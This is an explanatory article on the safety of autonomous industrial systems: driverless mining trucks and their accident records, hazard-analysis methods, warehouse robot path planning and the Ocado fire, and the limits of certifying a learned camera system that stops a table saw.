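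The record is less clear for an accident in February 2019 at Christmas Creek, a Fortescue iron ore mine, where a driverless truck reversed into a parked one. According to a press account that Haight and Burgess-Limerick quote, the driverless truck had stopped when it lost its wireless connection. After the connection returned, its lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light, detected the parked truck behind it. The driverless truck stayed still at first, but then reversed.

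The company's chief executive denied that the autonomous system had failed, while Haight and Burgess-Limerick think there was clearly some kind of communications error. Neither view explains why a truck would drive into an obstacle it had already detected. The system resumed as if the space behind the truck were clear, but it is not known whether a malfunction caused this.

A later accident at Goonyella, a coal mine in Queensland, followed a similar course and came closer to hurting someone. After a communications failure, an excavator operator lowered the bucket to the ground and left the cab. The connection returned while the operator was on the way back, and a waiting truck reversed into the excavator. Queensland's chief inspector of coal mines said the equipment had no defects, according to *Implications of an autonomous truck incident* in Australia's Mining Monthly.

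In all three cases, the danger came from the restart. At Goonyella and in the near miss with the two operators, the failure was also the reason people were outside their vehicles. The mining staff who worked with Hassall and colleagues pointed out that a truck recovering from an exception usually travels some distance before its obstacle detection is fully working again. Anyone who restarts it must therefore be sure the area is clear, and a controller far away can know this only if somebody at the truck checks.

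### Wet roads and the operating envelope

Jimblebar had another collision in March 2019, this time between two driverless trucks. During heavy rain, an unloaded truck lost traction and slid into the path of a loaded one. Andrew Chaplyn, DMIRS's director of mines safety, said the unloaded truck was travelling at about 14 km/h and the loaded one at about 27 km/h on impact, according to ATN's *WA examining autonomous truck collisions*. Nobody was hurt. BHP told the regulator that it had not applied its speed restrictions because the weather changed suddenly.

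The published accounts mention no malfunction. The trucks' speed was safe as long as the road was dry enough or somebody slowed them down when it was not. Pascoe and his co-workers, whom Haight and Burgess-Limerick quote on the Jimblebar incidents, explain that driverless trucks cannot "see" wet roads. The trucks rely on traction control and on people to set lower speeds for slippery stretches. Human drivers could notice the rain, slow down, and warn each other.

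The truck had no way to recognise in advance that it would breach its operating envelope. If a wet surface halves the braking in the earlier illustration, the truck needs 62 metres to stop from 40 km/h instead of 31, although neither its program nor its brakes have changed. The state's 2015 code of practice for autonomous mining contained a general statement about suspending work "during adverse weather", but Mining Technology found no other guidance in it on heavy rain.

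Mines can also make their own roads slippery by watering them. In July 2017, an unloaded truck was going down a curved ramp at 47 km/h when its rear wheels lost traction. It braked to 9 km/h while staying in its lane, but then left its planned path. This triggered emergency braking, and the truck slid into a bank of earth. The first investigation suggested that a water cart had put too much water on the ramp. Engineers who analysed the truck's data concluded that the truck had operated as designed.

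Braking can cause a truck to slide. At Jimblebar, trucks that lost their network connection stopped immediately, which often made them leave their lanes. Others slid when they suddenly detected an object, which could be a tumbleweed, because the system could not distinguish one from a vehicle. Making trucks stop for every doubtful object reduces the risk of hitting a person but increases the risk of sliding into someone else.

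Haight and Burgess-Limerick say it is unknown whether driverless trucks lose traction more often than trucks with drivers, although they think an alert, experienced driver would probably notice a wet road and adjust. Pascoe and his colleagues say driverless trucks at Jimblebar got into trouble in new ways and more often.

### Accidents without a malfunction

Haight and Burgess-Limerick found 53 incidents with driverless trucks in the Western Australian regulator's published summaries for 2010 to May 2021. In 18 of them, a vehicle with a driver entered a truck's path, and seven of these ended in a collision. In another ten, trucks lost traction on wet roads. Only ten resulted from failures of mechanical or electrical parts. The summaries are short and may leave out faults that investigators found later, but they suggest that more reliable parts would prevent only a minority of such incidents.

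Several correct actions can combine to cause an accident. In October 2018, a driverless truck had stopped on a ramp, and other trucks were passing it in a single lane. A worker started the stopped truck manually and drove it up the ramp into the path of one of the others. A truck takes a while to start broadcasting its position after a restart, so the approaching truck had no information about the one pulling out. The worker could not see behind the truck, and nothing in the cab showed that the broadcast had not started.

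An autonomous machine can also keep following its program when doing so no longer makes sense. In May 2019, a semi-autonomous bulldozer at Wilpinjong, a coal mine in New South Wales, reversed into an occupied excavator. No collision avoidance system was operating, and the mine relied on a rule that other machines should stay out of the bulldozer's lane. The bulldozer kept hitting the excavator for about 14 seconds because it was still heading for its programmed coordinates. The excavator operator was unhurt. The supervisor, a trainee in charge of three bulldozers, was looking for a fault in another one.

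Engineers have traditionally looked for hazards with failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). They list a system's components and how each could fail, then work out the consequences. A version called FMECA also rates how serious and how likely each failure is. For the water-cart collision, an engineer would consider brake failure, the truck's sensor missing an obstacle, and the screen in the cart losing power as possible causes, but none of these caused the collision.

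System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts from control instead of components. Analysts draw a diagram of who or what controls what, including people, with the instructions that go one way and the information that comes back. For each instruction, they ask whether it could be dangerous if somebody gives it wrongly, fails to give it, gives it too early or too late, or applies it in the wrong order or for the wrong length of time. Then they look for possible causes. Applied to the water-cart collision, the method might produce the following entries:

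| Instruction | How it can be dangerous | What happened at Jimblebar |
|---|---|---|
| Release the loop for use by trucks | Too early | The system released it before anyone had marked the junction |
| Tell drivers about the junction | Not given | Nobody communicated its intended use |
| Send the truck around the loop | Given in the wrong situation | A water cart was coming the other way |
| Brake | Too late | The truck could not stop from 40 km/h |

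The diagram would also show where information is missing. If nobody tells the control room that the junction has signs, the person who releases the loop cannot know whether drivers will recognise it. A simple remedy would be to keep every new road closed in the software until somebody has inspected it on the ground.

Such a table is easy to fill in with the accident report at hand. It is harder to say whether analysts would have thought of these entries beforehand, or whether they would have missed them with FMEA. When Hassall and colleagues tried both methods on driverless haulage with nine people from the industry, the FMECA table included a driver who checks the screen too rarely and a map that surveyors have built incorrectly. An analyst who counts drivers and maps as components can therefore find a good part of what went wrong in the water-cart case, although the participants found it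 difficult to apply the method to people instead of equipment.

They also identified the danger that a truck might move off while somebody approaches it. However, the workshop took place on 25 May 2021, one day after the regulator released Report 286 on such an event, so this result may not show that the methods work.

*Predicting Human-System Interaction Risks Associated with Autonomous Systems in Mining* (Hassall, Seligmann and colleagues, 2022) describes three workshops, each on a different kind of automated mining, that tested these two methods and two others. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the effectiveness of STPA at 3.83 and of FMECA at 3.70 on average, and they found STPA harder to learn. These averages are weak evidence about trucks, because the researchers did not collect the final questionnaires from the haulage workshop. The paper concludes that no method was significantly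 more effective than the others. For new systems, it suggests using STPA to find dangerous instructions and FMECA to rate them.

This seems sensible, since mine operators need to know what happens when the brakes work as well as when they fail. The accidents give a stronger reason to add STPA than the questionnaires do, because the water-cart collision could happen again even if a mine replaced every worn part in its trucks.

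### Does removing the drivers reduce the risk?

A list of accidents can mislead readers about driverless trucks. Trucks with drivers also collide, with somebody in the cab. In the collisions at Christmas Creek and at Jimblebar in 2019, both cabs were empty. In January 2018, lightning struck a driverless truck, and a tyre exploded and damaged the cab. Haight and Burgess-Limerick suggest counting this as a serious accident that automation avoided. Driverless trucks also spare people the vibration, the dust, and the climb in and out of a high cab.

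Figures from the mining companies support the argument. Rio Tinto compared its driverless sites with its other surface mines, and BHP compared Jimblebar with its mines that use drivers. *From truck driver awareness to obstacle detection* (Pascoe, McGough and Jansz, 2022) examines 998 safety incidents at a Western Australian mine that used both driverless trucks and trucks with drivers. Pascoe wrote the article with his thesis supervisors.

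| Comparison | Trucks with drivers | Driverless trucks |
|---|---|---|
| Rio Tinto: near misses per million truck hours | 2.76 | 0.27 |
| BHP: collision incidents | Other BHP mines as the baseline | 75% fewer at Jimblebar |
| Pascoe and colleagues: incidents per million hours driven, financial years 2014 to 2018 | 968 | 866 |

Rio Tinto's figures differ by a factor of ten, but those of Pascoe and colleagues differ by only about 11%. One reason may be that Rio Tinto counts near misses in which trucks could have collided, while Pascoe and colleagues include many other kinds of incident, such as those caused by the condition of the road. Driverless trucks could be much better at avoiding collisions but only slightly better at avoiding incidents overall.

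Another result from Jimblebar is harder to reconcile with this small difference. Haight and Burgess-Limerick cite an analysis by Pascoe and his co-workers in which the mine's overall rate of truck incidents fell from 590 to 51 per million hours between the 2014 and 2018 financial years, while BHP was introducing driverless trucks. *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining* (2024), a white paper, repeats this decline of more than 90% as evidence of lower risk. The two sets of rates probably differ in how incidents or hours were counted. Other changes at the mine during those four years could also have affected the rate.

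The Rio Tinto comparison has a similar weakness. Most of the company's driverless sites are in Australia, and Haight and Burgess-Limerick note that these may differ from its sites elsewhere in other ways. Better roads or stricter traffic rules could explain part of the gap. Only a very large difference of this kind could explain all of it, so driverless trucks probably reduce collisions. But none of these figures include injuries or deaths, which would be the most direct evidence that the mines have become safer for people.

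Total injuries can also fall while the risk to some workers rises. Suppose a pit has 40 truck drivers and 10 other workers, such as water-cart drivers, all with the same annual chance of injury. If the truck drivers leave and each remaining worker's risk doubles, the expected number of injuries still falls by 60%. The published comparisons give rates for trucks, so they cannot rule this out.

In January 2018, a light vehicle drove through a junction less than 10 metres from a driverless truck that had braked for it. Haight and Burgess-Limerick suspect that the light vehicle's driver relied on the truck to stop. If such trust becomes common, people will take risks around driverless trucks that they would not take around trucks with drivers, and on a wet road a driverless truck may not be able to stop.

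Pascoe and colleagues conclude that the driverless trucks changed the mine's risks but did not eliminate them. The most frequent hazard for trucks with drivers was the driver's lack of awareness, and for driverless trucks it was the condition of the road. This description is fair, but it is consistent with the argument for removing drivers, because a mine can have new hazards and still injure fewer people as long as it protects the workers who remain.

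### Larger fleets and changing rules

The number of driverless trucks has grown since 2021, when the regulator's incident summaries end. At Roy Hill, an iron ore mine in Western Australia, a fleet of 78 converted trucks has moved more than 500 million tonnes of material, according to the companies involved, as reported in The Construction Index's *Autonomous trucks haul half a billion tonnes* (2026). Smaller mines are also adopting the technology. Six converted trucks started work without safety drivers at a gold mine in July 2026, at first only on the day shift, according to a press release from the supplier EACON, *Autonomous Retrofitted HD1500 Fleet Begins Day-Shift Autonomous Operations in Western Australia* (2026).

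EACON puts its own worldwide total at more than 2,500 automated trucks. Haight and Burgess-Limerick cite an earlier forecast of about 1,800 from all manufacturers by the end of 2025. Even if the figures are based on different definitions, the older incident data come from a period with far fewer trucks, and from mines that may have had different equipment and roads.

While a mine converts its fleet, trucks with and without drivers often work together. Haight and Burgess-Limerick describe a mine that had to convert 82 trucks and could not separate the two groups because its road network was too complex. Mixed traffic makes driver training and map accuracy more important, since more people have to predict what a driverless truck will do.

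The rules are changing more slowly. Western Australia's chief inspector of mines told Australia's Mining Monthly that the regulator was reviewing WorkSafe WA's 2015 code, *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia*, to match the state's newer safety legislation and changes in technology. In February 2025, the regulator's page for the code still referred to approval under a 1994 law. One aim of the code is to describe how to demonstrate that a system is "safe and performing as designed". The truck that slid down the overwatered ramp in 2017 was performing as designed but was not safe, so mines need to demonstrate the two separately.

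The state has also prepared a broader code for mine traffic, *Road and traffic management at Western Australian mines*. It consulted the public on a draft in May 2025, and WorkSafe WA had published the code by August 2026. The code covers traffic management plans and standards for designing and maintaining haul roads. The road contributed as much as the truck to both collisions at Jimblebar, so mines may be able to prevent some accidents with driverless trucks by improving their signs and drainage.

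## Warehouse robot fleets that are part of each other's environment

Rain and other people's driving caused many of the haul trucks' problems, but a warehouse operator can keep both off the floor where its robots work. The system itself still creates unpredictability, because each robot has to get past hundreds of others, and whether a square will be free in ten seconds depends on what those robots do until then.

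### Who decides what on the floor

Kiva Systems, an American company that Amazon later bought, built early commercial fleets of this kind. *Coordinating Hundreds of Cooperative, Autonomous Vehicles in Warehouses* (Wurman, D'Andrea and Mountz, 2008) describes small robots that drive under shelving units, lift them, and carry them to stations at the edge of the floor, where workers pick out the goods. The first permanent installation started in 2006 with 30 robots. By 2011, one installation had 1,000, according to *Optimization and Coordinated Autonomy in Mobile Fulfillment Systems* (Enright and Wurman, 2011).

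Robots in Kiva's design have some freedom over how they travel but almost no control over what they fetch. A central program, the job manager, assigns orders to stations and selects the shelves and robots to serve them. Each robot's own software agent decides which station to visit first and plans a route using A*, a standard method for finding short paths. The robot follows the route by reading markers on the floor and detects obstacles with sensors at its front and back.

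Kiva's warehouse system made decisions as it went along, using rules of thumb such as preferring a nearby shelf that held several of the items needed. Its engineers did not try to calculate the best plan for the whole warehouse. Wurman and colleagues expected any optimised plan to be fragile because new orders arrived all day, a worker might need anywhere from four seconds to two minutes with a shelf, and the best assignment of jobs depended on how the robots got in each other's way.

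This made the system adaptable. When an electrician had to drive a cherry picker onto the floor of one warehouse, the staff blocked off the area in the software. The robots drove around it and kept the workers supplied.

### Planning many paths at once

Researchers call the traffic problem multi-agent path finding. *Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (Stern, Sturtevant and colleagues, 2019) sets out the standard version, in which the floor is a network of places and time passes in equal steps. At each step, a robot either waits or moves to a neighbouring place. A solution gives every robot a conflict-free path to its target. Two robots conflict if they occupy the same place at the same time, and planners usually also forbid them to swap places in one step, because they would meet halfway.

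On a square grid, a robot can move in four directions or wait, so it has five choices at each step. Two robots have 25 joint choices, and 100 robots have 5¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁶⁹. Merging sequences that lead to the same state made the workshop cart easy to check, but it doesn't help enough here because 100 robots can stand on 1,000 squares in about 6 × 10²⁹⁷ arrangements.

Finding the best paths for a fleet of robots is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm can solve every case without computing time growing explosively as the problem gets larger. But *Empirical Hardness in Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (Ren, Ewing and colleagues, 2025) reports that cases vary greatly in difficulty. Many are easier than the theory suggests because most robots never come near each other.

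Conflict-based search, a common planning method, takes advantage of this. It first plans each path as if the robot were alone. If two robots would reach a square at the same moment, it considers two alternatives, each of which keeps one of the robots off the square at that moment and replans only that robot's path. The method becomes slow in dense traffic, where avoiding one conflict often creates another.

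Planners can also limit how far ahead they resolve conflicts. The method in *Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding in Large-Scale Warehouses* (Li, Tinka and colleagues, 2020) ignores conflicts beyond a limited period until it replans. It handled up to 1,000 simulated robots, which filled 38.9% of the free squares on the map. Planners can therefore find workable paths despite the huge number of possible joint moves, but that number makes it impossible to test everything the fleet might do.

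### When one robot is a step late

A workable plan can fail if a robot falls behind. Suppose robot A crosses an intersection from west to east, and robot B crosses it from south to north:

| Step | A on time | A one step late | B as planned | B with a buffer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | West | West | Far south | Far south |
| 1 | Crossing | West | South | Far south |
| 2 | East | Crossing | Crossing | South |
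| 3 | East | East | North | Crossing |
| 4 | East | East | North | North |

If both robots are on time, B enters the crossing just as A leaves it. If A starts one step late, both enter the crossing at step 2 and collide, even though B keeps to its schedule.

In the last column, B avoids this by waiting one step at the start. If A is one step late, it leaves the crossing just as B arrives, but if A is two steps late, they collide at step 3. Researchers call a plan k-robust if it stays free of collisions when any robots fall up to k steps behind. The plan with the buffer is 1-robust.

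The buffer reduces capacity. Without it, one robot can pass through a crossing at every step. In a k-robust plan, robots must arrive at least k + 1 steps apart, so tolerating a one-step delay halves the crossing's maximum traffic, and tolerating a five-step delay cuts it to a sixth.

The loss can be much smaller on a floor where most crossings are not full. But large buffers can also make paths harder to find. With the planning method in *Robust Multi-Agent Pickup and Delivery with Delays* (2023), a robot that cannot find a path with enough buffer has to try again at the next step. A robot delayed for more than k steps in a row still needs a new path. *Introducing Delays in Multi-Agent Path Finding* (2023) criticises robust planning as overly conservative and computationally demanding.

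Another approach fixes the order in which the robots use each square but not the exact times. *A Holistic Architecture for Monitoring and Optimization of Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding* (Zahrádka, Mužíková and colleagues, 2025) uses an action dependency graph, which records which moves must be finished before another may start. In the example, B may enter the crossing only after A reports leaving it, so if A is 100 steps late, B waits 100 steps.

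*CREST* (2026), a paper on robots that rearrange warehouse shelves, explains why this prevents collisions for plans that are at least 1-robust. In such a plan, every move depends only on moves scheduled for earlier steps, so the earliest unfinished move can always start and the robots cannot all be waiting for each other. A plan without this property can get stuck. For example, if four robots are supposed to rotate simultaneously around a block of four squares, each waits for the next one to leave, and none of them moves.

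The drawback is that one robot's delay spreads to others. If B waits for A, the robots due to cross B's path later may have to wait too. Zahrádka and colleagues warn that in extreme cases the delay can reach the whole fleet. The robots remain safe, but their arrival times become hard to predict.

Zahrádka and colleagues tested whether new paths could recover the lost time. In 1,300 experiments with 5 to 25 simulated robots, they blocked one robot's path for seven seconds, as a person stepping onto the floor might. Their software calculated new paths if any robot would have to wait over two seconds longer than planned. In the experiments where this happened, about a third of the total, the new paths recovered an average of 27% of the lost time, compared with 7% when the software replanned at a random moment.

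### The fire at Erith

Collisions between robots can endanger people who are not near them. For example, a fire broke out on 16 July 2021 at a warehouse in Erith, London, where the online supermarket Ocado uses robots on a large grid to fetch groceries. London Fire Brigade's *Warehouse fire* (2021) records that around 800 staff evacuated before firefighters arrived. About 100 firefighters attended, and they brought the fire under control after two the next morning. The brigade received no reports of injuries.

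Ocado first said that the fire "appears to have been caused" by a collision of three robots, according to The Independent's *Major fire breaks out at Ocado warehouse after three robots collide*. Ten days after the fire, Ocado Group's *Statement regarding incident at Erith Customer Fulfilment Centre* (2021) stated outright that the collision was the cause. The company said that the fire had damaged less than 1% of the grid and that the site had been operating again since 18 July.

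In its account, last updated the morning after the fire, the fire brigade said the cause was under investigation and did not confirm the collision. The public explanation therefore relies on Ocado, which may well be right because it had access to the robots and their data.

Neither Ocado nor the fire brigade explains in these statements why the robots collided or how the collision started a fire. A planning error, a lost message, a broken wheel or a robot that miscalculated its position could have caused the collision, so the fire is poor evidence that coordination between the robots failed. These causes would need different remedies. A single robot can also start a fire. *Ocado warehouse fire caused by robot collision delays online food orders* (Bateman, 2021) attributes an earlier fire at Ocado's Andover warehouse to an electrical fault in a robot.

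Ocado credits fire protection measures, many of which it introduced after a 2019 safety review, with containing the damage at Erith. Such measures reduce the severity of a fire whatever started it, so they can help even if engineers cannot predict every collision.

### Learning to predict one's own robots

*DeepFleet* (2025), a paper by Amazon Robotics, describes four neural networks that forecast how robots in Amazon's warehouses will move. Amazon trained them on data from these warehouses, where hundreds of thousands of robots work. The models receive the robots' current and past positions, which way they are facing, their destinations and whether they are carrying anything. The models then predict what each robot will do next, and the software feeds these predictions back into the model to extend the forecast.

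Amazon tested the models on seven days of data from seven warehouse floors that it had left out of training. Each forecast covered 60 seconds.

| Model | How it represents the floor | Training data (robot-hours) | Position error | Congestion error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot-centric | Each robot and its nearest surroundings | 5 million | 8.68 m | 3.4% |
| Robot-floor | Each robot and the whole floor | 700,000 | 16.11 m | 9.6% |
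| Image-floor | An image of the whole floor | 3 million | 25.02 m | 186.6% |
| Graph-floor | A network of connected places | 2 million | 10.75 m | 14.2% |

The position error is the average distance between the predicted and actual paths after they are aligned in time as closely as possible, so a robot that takes the right route a little too slowly may add little to it. The congestion error is the error in forecasting the share of travel time that robots lose because of other robots. If a set of trips takes 100 minutes but would take 80 without interference, the share is 20%. An error of 3.4% would mean a forecast of about 19.3% or 20.7%.

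The robot-centric model predicted overall congestion accurately even though its predicted paths were almost nine metres off on average. This could be enough to warn of a traffic jam, but not for a technician to know which square will be empty in a minute. The figures are a weak guide to which design is best, because the models also differ greatly in size and training data. The comparison leaves out a simulation using Amazon's own control software, which would show how much learning adds.

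A company may have to learn from data how its own robot fleet will behave, even if its engineers understand every robot in it. One explanation is that the rules for each robot do not directly describe the traffic that results when hundreds of robots follow them. According to *DeepFleet*, the robots' interactions produce congestion, deadlocks and waves of traffic. A simulation could reproduce these effects, but matching a particular afternoon would require knowing which orders will arrive and how long each worker will take.

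However, a learned forecast may simply be faster or more convenient than a detailed simulation, so the models do not prove that every other method would fail. According to the paper, conventional planning methods perform well with simplified robots but worse when they must account for realistic movement.

The forecasts also provide little evidence about safety. When the robot-centric model predicts a move into a square that another robot has already reserved, the software makes the robot wait instead. The forecasts therefore assume that this rule works, so they cannot be used to estimate how often real robots collide.

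Using the forecasts to direct traffic could change the traffic they predict. If a model predicts a jam in one aisle and the software sends 50 robots through another, the jam could form in the second aisle instead. The model learned from traffic that did not respond to its forecasts, so its earlier error figures may no longer apply. Amazon would have to test the forecasts and the routing together.

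The paper describes such uses as still in development. According to *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), Amazon now reports that what it calls a fleet foundation model coordinates more than a million robots. The error figures from 2025 measure how well the models forecast traffic, not how well they control it.

### Would a central planner solve the problem?

One could reply that robots are unpredictable to each other only because each plans its own path. A single program that planned every path would have the information each robot now lacks. It could schedule A and B so that they never met, and no robot would need to predict another's movements.

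The reply is largely right about conflicts between plans, but a central planner cannot control when a wheel slips or a person drops a box. *From Discrete Plans to Real-World Execution* (2025) lists more ordinary reasons why robots depart from their plans, including limits on acceleration, communication delays and variation in how their controllers perform. Even with the perfect central planning assumed in the crossing example, A's delay causes a collision unless the plan includes a buffer or B waits for A to leave.

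The planner can also choose badly because it has no information about how long a disturbance will last. In two of the experiments by Zahrádka and colleagues, replanning at a random moment made the delay noticeably worse. The software found new paths while one robot was still blocked, and the new plan made another robot depend on the blocked one. Both plans were optimal given the information available when the software calculated them.

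Even the guarantee against collisions depends on accurate reports from the robots. Zahrádka and colleagues also built a small warehouse fleet with seven real robots and a central server. The robots do not detect or communicate with each other, and the server does not track their positions. It sends a robot into a square after the previous robot reports leaving it. If that report is wrong, the server may send the second robot into an occupied square, and only its bumper will detect the collision.

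Central planning can therefore prevent most collisions if the robots wait for each other and report correctly, but it cannot make their arrival times predictable. This is usually acceptable in a warehouse, because a robot that stops on a level floor is much less dangerous than a haul truck that brakes on a wet ramp. A technician who has to walk among the robots still needs better protection, such as a gate interlock, than a plan of where the robots should be.

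## A learned camera system that stops a saw before it reaches a hand

A joiner at a sliding table saw has to guide the wood towards the blade by hand, so a locked gate cannot keep people away from the danger as it can with warehouse robots. The standard safeguard is a hood that covers the blade above the wood. According to IFA (2024), the research institute of Germany's statutory accident insurers, operators often adjust the hood incorrectly, and serious hand injuries still occur.

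The German saw maker Altendorf sells an add-on system called Hand Guard. It has almost no decision autonomy, since it can only warn the operator, slow the blade, or stop and lower it. But it relies on a learned component to recognise hands.

### From camera image to lowered blade

Two cameras above the saw monitor an area of about 1.56 by 1.26 metres, and trained software looks for hands in the images. IMTEST's *World First* (2022), a press article, describes three stages. When a hand comes dangerously close, lights on the hood turn from green to red. The blade then slows noticeably. Finally, the saw stops the blade and lowers it below the table within a quarter of a second. The stop does no damage, and the saw is ready again within 10 or 20 seconds, depending on the account.

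BG BAU's *Sicherheitsvorrichtungen an Formatkreissägen* (2023), a leaflet from the construction industry's accident insurer, gives the blade's lowering time as 50 to 210 milliseconds. The certificate covers hand speeds of up to 2 metres per second, which is typical of a slip. At that speed, a hand travels 10 centimetres in 50 milliseconds and 42 centimetres in 210. If the blade takes the full 210 milliseconds to lower, the software has to recognise the hand more than 42 centimetres away, because the cameras and software also need time.

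A competing system from the manufacturer Felder uses the blade as an electrical sensor, so it does not have to recognise anything. When a hand comes within a few millimetres, the system lowers the blade within milliseconds. Engineers can specify this trigger as a number, but the short range leaves little time to react, since a fast hand covers 4 millimetres in 2 milliseconds.

The research institute Fraunhofer IPA tested both kinds of system at 0.2 to 2 metres per second. Both detected the test pieces and lowered the blade, but only the camera system left every test piece undamaged, according to Altendorf's *Fraunhofer IPA study on two current safety assistance systems* (2023). Altendorf has an interest in this result, and the Fraunhofer researcher it quotes limits the result to the chosen test conditions. The distances still make the result plausible. Learned recognition lets the saw react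 much earlier, but nobody can define exactly what it reacts to.

### What the certificate covers

No standard existed for this kind of camera system, so BGHM, the accident insurer for the wood and metal trades, set its own conditions. According to Altendorf (2022), the system had to work at hand speeds up to 2 metres per second, detect hands reliably enough, and meet performance level c. Performance levels run from a to e and are the machinery standard ISO 13849's counterpart to safety integrity levels. Level c allows between one and three dangerous failures per million hours.

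IFA tested the system with different skin colours, dirt, tattoos, lighting and hand positions, and BGHM certified it in May 2022. However, IFA classified it as an assistance system, not a protective device, so the hood has to stay on the saw. Classifying it as a protective device would require demonstrating that it recognises all hands in every work situation, which IFA considers impossible with machine learning.

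BG BAU's certificate lists the reliability of hand detection separately from the performance level of the controls, so level c probably describes the electronics and conventional software that act on a detection, not how often the system misses a hand. Kampf's *Milestone in occupational safety*, an account from the industrial group whose engineers advised Altendorf, mentions a second camera for redundancy and separate channels that test the circuits. These measures can reveal a failed camera or a broken circuit, but the system can still miss a hand when all its parts work.

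There is little public evidence on how often this happens. IFA, BG BAU and Altendorf all report successful tests, but none gives a miss rate.

### Why nobody can fully specify a hand

At CERN, engineers could write a formula about an open door because a door switch has only two positions. A similar formula for the saw might be:

G (hand near blade → blade lowered in time)

A model checker could verify the part of the program that turns the signal "hand detected" into a command to lower the blade, but not whether the signal is right, because that would require a definition of "hand".

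Suppose a programmer defines a hand as a skin-coloured shape with five fingers. This rule fails for a gloved hand, a fist, a joiner's hand with a missing finger, and a thumb that sticks out from under a board. If the programmer loosens the rule, pale wood may stop the saw. The possible images are also too many to list, since a grey image of only 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, has about 10²⁴⁰⁸² possible versions. The model checker at CERN also worked with a large number of input combinations, but there the requirement determined the right outputs for every combination, and no written rule does this for pictures of hands.

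Labelled examples therefore take the place of a specification, as they do for recognising people. Training adjusts the software to match the labels as closely as possible, so any wrong labels become part of the specification. For images without labels, nobody has chosen what the software's output should be. The software may also learn an accidental pattern. If most of the pictures with hands came from a bright workshop and most of those without came from a dark one, it might learn to detect brightness instead of hands.

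*Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments* (Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues, 2026) describes a more systematic way to collect data for a person detector. It starts by defining the operating envelope, including the lighting, particles in the air, objects that people carry, and how fast people move. It assumes, for example, that nobody walks faster than 1.6 metres per second or moves an arm faster than 2 metres per second. Listing these conditions helps developers find gaps in the data, but it produces many combinations. If IFA's five test factors had six values each, there would be 7,776 combinations, not counting variations in the shape of the wood.

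### Gloves, dust and low sun

IFA states that Hand Guard does not learn during operation. The workshop around it keeps changing, however, so distribution shift can still occur.

Altendorf's *HAND GUARD* (2026) says that the system recognises "suitable gloves", which implies that some gloves are unsuitable. A workshop that switches to another brand may unknowingly choose gloves unlike those in the training data. Sawdust on a lens gradually reduces contrast, and low sun through a window can cause glare and hard shadows. *GDPR-Compliant Person Recognition in Industrial Environments Using MEMS-LiDAR and Hybrid Data* (Basile, Sprute and colleagues, 2026) describes learned camera systems for recognising people as sensitive to lighting and visibility. A hand in an unusual grip, with all but two fingertips hidden by a narrow strip of wood, may look nothing like the hands in the training data. Any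 of these conditions could plausibly cause the system to miss a hand, but none is a documented cause of failure in Hand Guard.

A start-up test offers some protection. The blade cannot start until the software finds both of the operator's hands, so unfamiliar gloves may only delay the work. But the test covers only those hands at that moment. The operator may put on the gloves later, and dust may build up during the day.

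It would help if the software could detect unfamiliar images and stop the saw. Steimers and Schneider explain in *Sources of Risk of AI Systems* why this is difficult. Many classifiers in effect draw a boundary between "hand" and "no hand" and assign high confidence to images far from it. That confidence is reliable only for kinds of images that were plentiful in the training data, so the software may confidently classify an unfamiliar glove as "no hand".

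### A person detector with published results

Kurzidem and colleagues at the research institute Fraunhofer IKS provide figures for a similar function on a robot arm. In their laboratory, people and driverless vehicles share a production hall with the arm, and three ceiling cameras monitor the area. The arm should stop for a person but keep working when a vehicle passes.

In their test set of 2,520 images, the detector missed 1,897 of the 7,532 labelled people, or about 25%. They deliberately included difficult cases, so the miss rate on an ordinary shift would probably be much lower. The problem cases they identified include people crouching to tie a shoe, hidden behind a box they are carrying, or wearing clothing such as a fire protection suit.

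Their target is performance level b, which they express as fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour. To reach it, they propose combining nine consecutive images, so that the detector fails only if it misses the person in all nine. The probability of this is 0.2518⁹, or about 4 × 10⁻⁶. They note that this calculation is valid only if the misses are statistically independent.

The detector's misses are unlikely to be independent from one image to the next. At 30 images per second, nine images cover only 0.3 seconds, and a person tying a shoe looks almost the same in all of them. If the detector never recognises 1% of the people who approach the arm, checking more images will not reduce that share.

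The proposal also compares a probability per group of images with a limit per hour. Converting between them requires assuming how often people come within reach of the arm. If the detector fails on 4 in a million such occasions, it stays within the limit at two occasions per hour but not at three.

Kurzidem and colleagues add a conventional motion detector as a fallback. It can detect a moving worker in any clothing, but it may overlook someone who is lying still. It also reacts to passing vehicles, which the arm is supposed to ignore.

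Acceptance tests for similar cameras involve few trials. DGUV Test's *Principles for the testing of Person Detection Systems for Mobile Machinery* (2026) covers cameras that warn the drivers of construction machines. A person stands or kneels in at least 20 positions, and stands partly hidden in at least 10 more, each time with and without a high-visibility vest and helmet. The system has to detect the person in all of these trials, at least 60 in total, and it must not classify a barrel-sized cylinder the same colour as the vest as a person. Even if these trials were a random sample of real situations, 60 successes would only rule out a miss rate above about 5%. The tests are also run without heavy rain, dust, fog or smoke.

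The *Human Form Recognition Camera Specification* (2026) from Balfour Beatty, a British construction company, requires a detection accuracy above 95% and a separate test with difficult cases. The separate test is important because accuracy can be misleading. If one image in 25 shows a person, a system that never reports anybody is 96% accurate.

### Three million hours without a failure

Since engineers can't check a detector against a definition, they might run it for a long time and count its failures. The relief valve described earlier is seldom needed, so its safety integrity level (SIL) limits failures per demand. Hands come near a saw blade far more than once a year, and for such functions IEC 61508 limits dangerous failures per hour. The rate for SIL 2 must be below 10⁻⁶ per hour.

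The earlier estimate for a vehicle on a highway applies to the saw as well: about three million hours without a failure rule out a rate of 10⁻⁶ with 95% confidence. The formula behind it follows from a constant failure rate of λ per hour. In a very short interval of h hours, a system fails with probability λh and works with probability 1 − λh. A test of t hours contains t/h of these intervals, so the system survives the whole test with probability (1 − λh)^(t/h). As the intervals get shorter, this approaches e^(−λt). Setting it to 0.05 gives the required time for any rate:

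t = ln 20 / λ ≈ 3 / λ

For a rate of 10⁻⁶, one machine would need 342 years, and 100 machines running without pause would need 3.4 years. Real saws stand idle most of the time:

| Required rate per hour | Matching levels | Hours without a failure | 100 machines running without pause | 100 saws used 1,000 hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10⁻⁵ | SIL 1, performance level b | 300,000 | 4 months | 3 years |
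| Below 3 × 10⁻⁶ | Performance level c | 1 million | 14 months | 10 years |
| Below 10⁻⁶ | SIL 2, performance level d | 3 million | 3.4 years | 30 years |
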